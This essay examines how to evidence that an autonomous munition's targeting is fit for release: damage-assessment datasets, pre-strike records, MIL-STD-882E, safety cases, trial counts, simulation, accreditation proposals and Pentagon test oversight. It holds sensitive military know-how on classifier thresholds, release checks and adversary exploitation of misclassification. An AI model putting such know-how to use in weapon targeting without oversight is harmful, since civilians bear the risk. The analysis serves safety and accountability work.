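Much of the research on automated damage assessment concerns buildings. The best-known dataset, xBD, came out in 2019 and contains satellite images taken before and after 19 natural disasters, with more than 850,000 outlined buildings. People rated the damage to each building on a four-level scale, from no damage to destroyed.

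The researchers scored their first model by F1, which combines precision *P* with the detection rate *R*:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

On a scale where a perfect model scores 1, this model scored 0.66 on undamaged buildings, 0.47 on destroyed ones and only 0.01 on those with major damage. The winner of a public competition later scored about 0.8 overall, but that score also gave credit for finding the buildings.

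Competition scores like this come from new images of the same disasters that supplied the training examples. A flood, an earthquake and a missile also leave different traces. A missile that enters through a wall can wreck a command post and leave its roof almost intact, so an overhead satellite image would show little or no damage.

Newer research uses radar, which works at night and through cloud or smoke. BRIGHT, a dataset released in 2025, pairs ordinary images from before an event with radar images from after it, and covers explosions and war as well as natural disasters. In a 2025 study of Gaza, Corey Scher and Jamon Van Den Hoek used satellite radar to map damage weekly over the first year of the war. They detected 92.5 per cent of the damage in United Nations reference data, with a false-positive rate of 1.2 per cent.

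These figures are impressive for mapping a heavily bombed territory, where about three-fifths of all buildings were damaged by the end of the year. At that base rate, about 99 per cent of the buildings flagged would be damaged. But if the same method searched a town of 1,000 buildings of which 5 had been hit, it would on average flag 4.6 damaged buildings and 11.9 undamaged ones, so only 28 per cent of the flagged buildings would be damaged. The method is far better for mapping widespread destruction than for checking a single strike, and the radar images are too coarse to show the condition of one truck.

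No public test from 2025 or 2026 appears to measure how reliably software can tell a destroyed military vehicle from a damaged one. The building studies do not address identity either, since a model can correctly label a house "destroyed" without information about who lived there.

In Ukraine, drone video has made assessment much faster. An attack drone's video usually cuts out at or just before impact, but a second drone often films the aftermath from a distance. Ukrainian units upload such videos to earn points, which they can exchange for equipment. When the scheme became widely known in 2025, a damaged tank earned 20 points and a destroyed one 40, so staff checking the videos had to tell damaged tanks from destroyed ones, as BDA requires.

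A second drone helps because it keeps filming after the strike, and from a different angle. It might show a crane's hook that the first camera missed, or people running from the vehicle. But when units earn points for the strikes they submit, they have an incentive to submit successes and overstate the damage, and none to submit footage of a mistaken strike on a tractor.

### What to record before release

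Because evidence gathered after a strike is so poor, the most useful record is often the one a system makes before it fires. Sari divides target verification into four elements, which provide a reasonable structure for this record.

| Element | What the launcher munition should record |
|---|---|
| Information gathering | Original images from several angles, with times, positions and sensor faults |
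| Reliability assessment | Scores for every possible label, the threshold, the software version and any signs of unfamiliar input |
| Legal characterization | The target profile, who approved it and when, and the intelligence behind it |
| Individuation | The vehicle's whole track, including every gap and every other vehicle that came close |

The munition should also record the result of each release check, with the value and age of the data behind it. "Nearest patrol 2 kilometres away, reported 14 seconds ago" is much more useful to an investigator than "Friendly positions: pass". If a person approved the attack, the record should include what the screen showed, for how long, and what the person did. Without these details, nobody can tell whether an officer ignored a visible hook or never had a picture that showed one.

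The original images are more useful than the boxes and labels drawn on them. With the images and the exact software version, engineers can rerun the classifier and check whether a different threshold would have stopped the attack. Someone who was not involved can also examine the vehicle in the images without knowing that the munition classified it as a launcher.

The record has to leave the munition before impact. An uncompressed black-and-white image of 640 by 480 pixels, at one byte per pixel, is about 2.5 million bits. Compressed to a tenth of that size, it takes about 2.5 seconds to send over a link that carries 100,000 bits per second. Four images would take ten seconds, which is acceptable while the munition circles but would take half of a 20-second dive. If the link is jammed, the munition could pass the record to another aircraft or drop a small recorder, with the data encrypted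 in case an enemy finds it. If it can do neither, commanders have to decide in advance whether to allow attacks that leave no record.

Records of attacks alone would be misleading, so the munition should also keep records of at least a sample of the vehicles it rejected. Engineers cannot calculate a false-alarm rate without knowing how many trucks it examined. Any launchers in the sample would also show where the checks had ruled out valid targets.

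The record of a strike needs an exact time and place so that investigators can match it to a report from a hospital or a family weeks later. A munition's data can show why it classified a truck as a launcher, but investigators may need evidence from the driver's employer to establish that the vehicle was a truck. An army that wants to use its field record in a safety case therefore has to keep accepting outside evidence, including from people on the other side of the front line.

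## What evidence could show that a system is fit to release weapons?

A munition has no field record before its first mission, so the decision to field it has to rest on analysis and tests. American engineers organise much of that work under the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E System Safety* (2012), a standard for finding hazards in military equipment and reducing the risk from them. GlobalSpec's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023) lists an amended version from September 2023 as the latest edition. Conference slides by Hales (2023) connect the amendment to the Pentagon's work on reducing civilian harm. A working group then found 62 gaps in the standard, according to DeLuca (2024), but a successor, MIL-STD-882F, needed further approval and does not appear to be out yet.

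### Severity and probability

Under the 2012 text, risk combines the severity of a mishap with its probability. Any hazard that could kill someone is "catastrophic", the highest of four severity levels. Probability runs from "frequent" down to "improbable", which generally means less than one in a million, and a separate level covers hazards that designers have eliminated. A matrix rates each combination of severity and probability as a high, serious, medium or low risk. A catastrophic hazard is a high risk if it is frequent, probable or occasional, serious if it is remote, and medium even if it is improbable.

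An attack on a civilian truck would be rated catastrophic because it could kill the driver. A strike that killed 120 children would get the same rating because the scale has no higher level.

The probability levels describe either the life of one item or a whole fleet. The launcher munition can attack only once, so the fleet description fits it better than "likely to occur often in the life of an item". At the error rates assumed earlier, about half of the vehicles it declares to be launchers are trucks. A fleet would therefore hit trucks constantly, which makes the risk high.

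The standard also ranks remedies. Designers should eliminate a hazard if they can. Otherwise they should alter the design, then add safety devices, then add warnings, and rely on procedures and training last. Doctrine and training never count as eliminating a hazard. This ranking suits a munition that might explode in a depot, but it suits wrong engagements less well, because the best protection for truck drivers may be an order to use the munition only where there are no trucks. Engineers can strengthen such an order by building it into the munition, for instance as a lock that prevents arming outside a given area.

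### How much control the software has

According to the Department of Defense, the probability that a single software function will fail is hard to determine and cannot be based on historical data. For software, the standard therefore combines the severity of a hazard with how much control the software has over the hardware. Together these set the "level of rigour", which is the depth and breadth of analysis and testing the programme must do. The table shows one plausible way to classify different versions of the launcher munition for a hazard that could kill.

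| What the software does | Control category | Required work |
|---|---|---|
| Dives, with no chance for anyone to intervene | 1, autonomous | Analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code, and in-depth safety testing |
| Dives unless an independent safeguard stops it in time | 2, semi-autonomous | The same |
| Cannot dive until an operator approves, with several independent safeguards | 3, redundant fault tolerant | The same, but without analysis of the code |
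| Gives the operator background information only | 4, influential | Analysis of requirements and architecture, and in-depth safety testing |

Giving the operator a veto does not reduce the required work, which is sensible when the operator has 20 seconds to use it. The work is not strictly mandatory, though. If a programme leaves out part of the work for the top two rows, it must record a high risk, and its manager can then either pay for the missing work or ask a senior official to accept the risk.

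### Software that works as specified

This work is meant to give confidence that software will perform as required. But if the requirement is to attack any vehicle that scores above 0.8, software that attacks a crane truck scoring 0.93 has met it, and an inspector who read every line of code would find no fault.

Engineers could instead write the requirement that matters, that the system never attack a civilian truck, but they would struggle to trace it to the code. No single weight in a neural network represents "truck", so an inspector could read every weight without knowing which trucks the network will misclassify. Engineers can examine the training data and count errors in tests, but this gives them an error rate only for the vehicles they tested and doesn't prove how the network will classify others.

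The standard is still useful for the munition's arming circuits, navigation and release checks, where engineers can write a requirement and confirm that the software meets it. Evidence that the system identifies targets correctly has to come mainly from trials, and somebody has to explain why the results of trials in one place justify attacks in another.

### A safety case for the launcher munition

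A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), of the British firm Adelard, wrote safety case templates for the UK's defence laboratory, Dstl. The templates cover autonomous systems that use machine learning, and weapons are only one possible application.

Their method has three parts: claims, which are assertions about the system; evidence, which is the factual basis for the claims; and arguments, which explain why the evidence supports them. The claim "The system is adequately safe" is too vague to test, so the writer makes it more precise and divides it into subclaims until evidence can support or refute each one directly. Each step also needs a side claim to justify it, for example that the subclaims together cover everything that could go wrong.

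For the launcher munition, the top claim might be that it makes fewer than one wrong engagement per 1,000 flights. The claim would apply only to software version 4, in daylight and dry weather, over farmland with no more than two trucks per square kilometre.

| Subclaim | Evidence | A reason to doubt it |
|---|---|---|
| Location: the munition places a vehicle within 100 metres of its true position, or reports that it cannot | Flights over surveyed vehicles, with jamming and spoofing | The enemy may have a new way of spoofing |
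| Identity (weakest link): it mistakes fewer than one truck in 200,000 for a launcher | Flights over varied traffic, recorded images, records of the training data | Trucks in the box may differ from those in the tests |
| Tactical awareness: its information on friendly forces, civilians and the target's condition is current | Exercises with moving patrols, late messages and people entering the scene | Something important may be missing from its list of facts |
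| Holding fire: it never dives if a check returns "fail" or "unknown" | Tests of all 729 combinations of results at its deterministic checkpoint, and flights with the link cut | A check may pass on false information |

The identity figure follows from the top claim. If the munition examines 200 trucks per flight, one wrong engagement per 1,000 flights means one mistake per 200,000 trucks, even if nothing else goes wrong. The munition assumed so far has a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent, which is 4,000 times higher.

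The identity claim is also the weakest because it depends on a side claim, that the test trucks resemble the trucks in the box. Before a war starts, engineers cannot collect a sample of the trucks that will be used in it. For the other claims, they can survey a vehicle's position and try every combination of check results, and commanders can keep missions short so that less happens unnoticed.

Bloomfield and colleagues also ask writers to look for "defeaters", reasons a claim may lack support. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the opposite, such as a test flight in which the munition dived at a crane truck. An undercutting defeater, such as the absence of crane trucks from the test site, only weakens the support. They suggest going further and writing a counter-case to try to refute the claim.

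The people who write a safety case usually want it to succeed. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious design flaws, partly because those involved assumed it was safe anyway. Having an outside team argue that a system is unsafe would make such an assumption harder to keep.

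One of the templates surrounds a learned component with guards that monitor its environment, health and behaviour. An environment guard could restrict the munition to the conditions covered by its safety case, for example by blocking attacks in snow if every trial took place in dry weather.

### How many trials?

Suppose each flight has the same chance *p* of a wrong engagement, and the flights are independent. The chance of completing *n* flights without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To show with 95 per cent confidence that *p* is below 1 in 1,000, testers need enough flights that a munition with a rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 would have no more than a 5 per cent chance of passing:

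n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 0.001) ≈ 2,995

A good approximation is 3 divided by the rate.

| Rate to rule out | Flights needed, with no wrong engagement |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | About 3 million |

A single wrong engagement raises the number of flights needed to demonstrate a rate of 1 in 1,000 to about 4,700. Even a munition with a true rate of 1 in 10,000, ten times better than necessary, would have about a 26 per cent chance of at least one wrong engagement in 2,995 flights, and so of needing the longer test.

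Testers can remove the warhead and recover the munition, so 3,000 flights would not require 3,000 munitions. At 20 flights a day, the tests would take 150 days. Making the flights independent is harder. If a test range has 200 trucks, and each truck gives the same result on every pass, 3,000 flights provide only 200 independent results. Even if the munition made no mistakes, testers could be 95 per cent confident only that it misidentifies fewer than about 1.5 per cent of trucks.

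Testers could get more variety by flying the camera over public roads and running the classifier on the recordings. Ruling out an error rate of 1 in 200,000 takes about 600,000 different trucks, which is feasible but would need a lot of filming. But most trucks on a motorway are unlike those on a farm track, and none of them has a net over it.

### When a test result stops applying

The calculation assumes that future flights resemble the test flights. Suppose that one truck in 10,000 in the tests carried a folded crane, and that the munition mistakes one crane truck in 20 for a launcher but never mistakes any other truck. Its false-match rate is then 1 in 200,000, which is the limit in the safety case. In a box beside a large building site, where one truck in ten carries a crane, the same munition has a rate of 1 in 200. The chance of at least one false match among 200 trucks rises from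 0.1 to 63 per cent.

An enemy changes the conditions deliberately. Once launcher crews learn that the munition confuses launchers with crane trucks, they can park among crane trucks every day. Testers should hire people to play the enemy, but a rate measured against those people's tricks is weak evidence of how the munition will perform against tricks they did not think of.

Software updates raise a different problem, because a retrained network may make new mistakes anywhere, including on vehicles the old one recognised. If developers update the software every week, the version tested will be about 21 versions out of date by the end of a 150-day test. Running each new version on stored images takes only hours and catches many new errors, but only on traffic that has already been recorded. The Adelard template for changes calls for evidence that the agreed changes are adequate, that engineers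 have implemented and deployed them correctly, and that the process for making changes is sound. In the United States, a substantial change can also require a new senior review under Directive 3000.09.

### What simulation can add

Engineers can run more trials in simulation. They can put a bus beside the launcher 10,000 times, at different speeds and in different light, without endangering anyone. They can also change one thing at a time, which is almost impossible on a test range. Simulation can test release checks nearly as well as flying can, because the checks receive the same kinds of message in both.

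Hall, an analyst who worked on autonomy for the US Joint Staff, called for more investment in simulation in *Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety* (2017) because operators find it increasingly hard to predict how a system will perform against an enemy who adapts. But programmers have to supply every trick a simulated enemy uses and every detail of a simulated truck. A neural network may also react differently to computer-generated images than to photographs.

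Engineers can check the simulator by recreating real flights in it, but the number of real flights limits what they learn. If they recreate 300 flights and the result matches every time, they can be 95 per cent confident, by the arithmetic above, that simulator and reality disagree in fewer than about 1 flight in 100. Even if the system then completed a million simulated flights without a wrong engagement, its real rate of wrong engagements could still be nearly 1 in 100. Simulation is therefore much better at finding mistakes than at showing that there are almost none.

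### "Safe to operate" and "operate safely"

In the British armed forces, one set of authorities certifies that equipment is "safe to operate", and another confirms that its users are trained to "operate safely". Spayne, Lacey and colleagues (2025), in *Operating itself safely*, use the example of a handgun. The gun has design and maintenance certificates, and the soldier is qualified to judge when to pull the trigger. If software inside the weapon makes that judgement, certifying the equipment and certifying its user begin to overlap.

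Peter Spayne, a Royal Navy weapon engineer, did this research at Cranfield University. *Autonomy is the answer, what was the question again?*, an earlier conference paper by Spayne, Lacey and colleagues, explains why neither the equipment authorities nor the training authorities can fill the gap. The equipment authorities cannot assess a learned model with their usual software certification, and the training authorities know how to train people but not how to validate training data.

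The group proposes a third certificate, "safe to operate itself safely". Assessors would examine everything from individual computations and training data to the weapon's effect on the communities around it. They would also ask early on whether the task needs autonomy. A system that passed would get interim accreditation for a specific environment. Full accreditation would follow extensive and consistent use, and the authorities could withdraw it at any time.

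Tying the first certificate to one environment is sound because test results quickly stop applying as conditions change. Full accreditation is harder to justify for a munition that destroys itself and its target. Wrong engagements often go unreported, so a long run of apparently good missions may reflect poor reporting. People living in the area bear the risk while the evidence accumulates. The conference paper does not specify how many missions would be enough.

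The framework is still a proposal. It draws on 20 interviews with defence and industry staff, most of whom confused automation with autonomy. Cranfield University said in late 2025 that the framework was still being tested in workshops. The researchers expect that some systems will never qualify, and they considered it unviable to buy systems meant to be autonomous as a rule.

### Safety boards and release certificates

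In the United States, weapons that more than one service may use in joint operations go through a joint safety review, which leads to a Weapon Safety Endorsement. Hall wrote in 2017 that the process begins early in development and covers storage, handling, transport and use throughout the weapon's life. Lawyers review the weapon separately. Hall thought the process would need only minor modification for autonomous weapons. That is plausible for preventing an inadvertent release, but he did not explain how reviewers would establish that a munition can distinguish trucks from launchers.

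British certificates for air-launched weapons have a narrower purpose. In the UK government's *The Model Air Launched Weapon Release Certificate*, the signatory certifies that the weapon's carriage, release and jettison have been assessed on named aircraft, which can include drones such as the Reaper. It applies within stated limits on conditions such as vibration, height, speed and dive angle. Its central declaration does not mention recognising targets, so a munition with a valid certificate could leave its aircraft cleanly and then dive at the crane truck.

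The format could still be useful. Engineers could write similar limits for identifying targets, covering weather, traffic density, the kinds of truck in the tests and the software version, and the certificate would not apply outside them. These limits would be harder to stay within than a speed limit, because pilots can read their speed from an instrument, but no instrument shows an operator how much the local trucks differ from those in the tests.

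### The Pentagon's test office

Test results are more convincing when someone other than the manufacturer or the service buying the weapon has checked them. In the United States, the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation does this job, and the director's office has overseen realistic weapons tests for more than four decades. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts to the office. Its authorised civilian posts fell from 126 to 30, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), and all contractor support had to end within seven days.

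Hegseth argued that an internal review had found redundant work that the law did not require, according to Military Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon’s testing office in half, appoints new leader* (2025). The department expected to save more than $300 million a year. It also said the change would empower the armed services, which have their own test teams, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* (2025).

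*Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit by GAO, Congress's auditor, found that the reorganisation streamlined some processes but left the remaining staff with more work than they could handle, some of it outside their expertise. Staff told the auditors that this increased the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented shortfalls. The office's oversight list shrank from 265 programmes to 173, partly because some programmes had finished testing or had ended. By February 2026 the list included only 15 of about 110 efforts on a fast-track route to fielding, and staff feared that the services could use that route to avoid some tests. The audit identified a risk but no confirmed case of a defective weapon reaching troops this way.

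The office also lost standing. A letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) quotes GAO as finding that senior civilians had put the office "on more equal standing" with the military leaders of weapon programmes. That standing matters when testers have to tell those leaders that a weapon is not ready.

On 30 July 2026 the office withdrew 25 years of unclassified annual reports from public view. According to The Straits Times' *Pentagon restricts access to weapons testing reports* (2026), the department feared that adversaries could use AI to combine scattered details into profiles of American weaknesses. Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) notes that the law requires the office to publish these reports.

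The department's concern is reasonable in principle, since an enemy who read that a munition confuses crane trucks with launchers would exploit the weakness. But the office could publish an overall error rate and the number of trials without describing the mistakes. If it publishes nothing, outsiders cannot check a claim such as "fewer than one in 1,000".

### The case for speed and the case against

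Hegseth's memo of 5 November 2026 is also meant to speed up approvals for buying and fielding weapons that shoot down or disable drones. According to Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, the memo instructs officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use these weapons as a "risk of inaction" and report it to a special task force. Completed legal reviews go to the Pentagon's lawyers through the task force's legal adviser. Vincent does not report that the memo drops any particular test.

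The main argument for fielding weapons quickly is that waiting also kills people. Unauthorised drones have repeatedly flown over American bases, and a defence that is still in testing protects nobody. Hegseth made the general argument in a November 2025 speech: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." The results of long tests also go out of date, because a munition that spends a year in trials has been tested against the enemy as it was a year earlier. Recording delays makes sense too, because safety reviewers can easily overlook the harm done by holding a weapon back.

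The main argument against skipping tests to save time is that the harm done by haste is harder to see than the harm done by delay, as it is when release checks are loosened. If officials record only the harm done by delay, going faster will always look better in their figures. A fair record would also include every wrong engagement and near miss by a weapon for which a test was skipped.

Undocumented shortfalls are also worse than known ones. If testing shows that the munition confuses crane trucks with launchers, a commander can keep it away from building sites, but the commander has no reason to do that if no test included crane trucks.

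Speed and testing conflict less if testing starts earlier. In a separate review, GAO found that Pentagon policies for the acquisition routes that account for most weapons spending largely did not call for involving testers early, testing repeatedly during development or using digital twins, which are detailed software models of a system. The armed forces could also start using the systems in easier settings, such as open sea, while testing continues for harder ones.

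### Who may set an acceptable rate?

A limit of one wrong engagement per 1,000 flights would still allow about 5 in 5,000 flights and 50 in 50,000. Someone has to decide whether that is acceptable.

MIL-STD-882E defines acceptable risk as risk that the appropriate authority is willing to accept without further mitigation. A separate Pentagon instruction names the authorities, and a representative of the weapon's military users must agree before anyone accepts a serious or high risk. In Britain, named officers and officials called duty holders accept risks to life. More senior duty holders may tolerate more severe risks, but they must all keep risks as low as reasonably practicable.

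These arrangements work best when the people at risk are soldiers and sailors, because their commanders have reason to speak up for them. Truck drivers in enemy territory have no one to represent them in these decisions. The programme manager wants to field the munition and its users want to destroy launchers, so both have reason to favour a generous limit.

The law restricts what these officials can accept. No error rate permits an attack on a vehicle that the attacker knows to be civilian. The duty to take feasible precautions also continues when the error rate is below the accepted limit. If a cheap second sensor would halve the number of civilian trucks hit, an army could not refuse it merely because the munition already met its limit of 1 error in 1,000.

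Ministers or other elected leaders could reasonably set the maximum number of civilian deaths they would tolerate for each type of weapon and environment, since they answer to the public for how a war is fought. Independent testers would judge whether a weapon meets that limit, and commanders could tighten it for a particular mission but not loosen it. Ministers may dislike publishing such a number, but without one, the engineer who sets the threshold for classifying an object as a "launcher" ends up making the choice.

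### Is human performance the right comparison?

Many people would accept an autonomous weapon that makes fewer mistakes than soldiers. Spayne and colleagues note that people are unpredictable too, and that armies come to trust them through training and repeated good performance. Holding the weapon to a human standard also avoids requiring perfection when the alternative is a tired human crew.

Certifying any weapon that outperforms people, however, would require more evidence than it seems to. Armies rarely know how often their people attack the wrong target, because they seldom count the occasions when someone could have made that mistake but didn't. Suppose crews attack the wrong target 1 time in 1,000 and the munition 1 time in 2,000. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, testers would need about 47,000 trials of each. Showing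 that a munition meets a fixed limit takes only 3,000 trials, provided that it makes no mistakes in them.

Systems with the same average error rate can also carry different risks. If 1,000 crews each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of error and err independently, they will make about one mistake in total, and rarely more than three. A thousand munitions with the same software share the same weaknesses. In an extreme case, all of them might mistake a new model of farm truck for a target on the same day. Their long-run error rate could still match that of the crews, so a limit based only on the average would miss the risk of a thousand wrong attacks at once. Commanders can reduce that risk by releasing a few munitions at a time and checking the results before sending more.

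The comparison also needs a realistic alternative. A commander who can wait an hour for a drone with a working video link should compare the munition with a person studying that drone's video. If no drone is coming, the alternatives may be letting the launcher escape or shelling the area, which could kill more civilians than the munition would.
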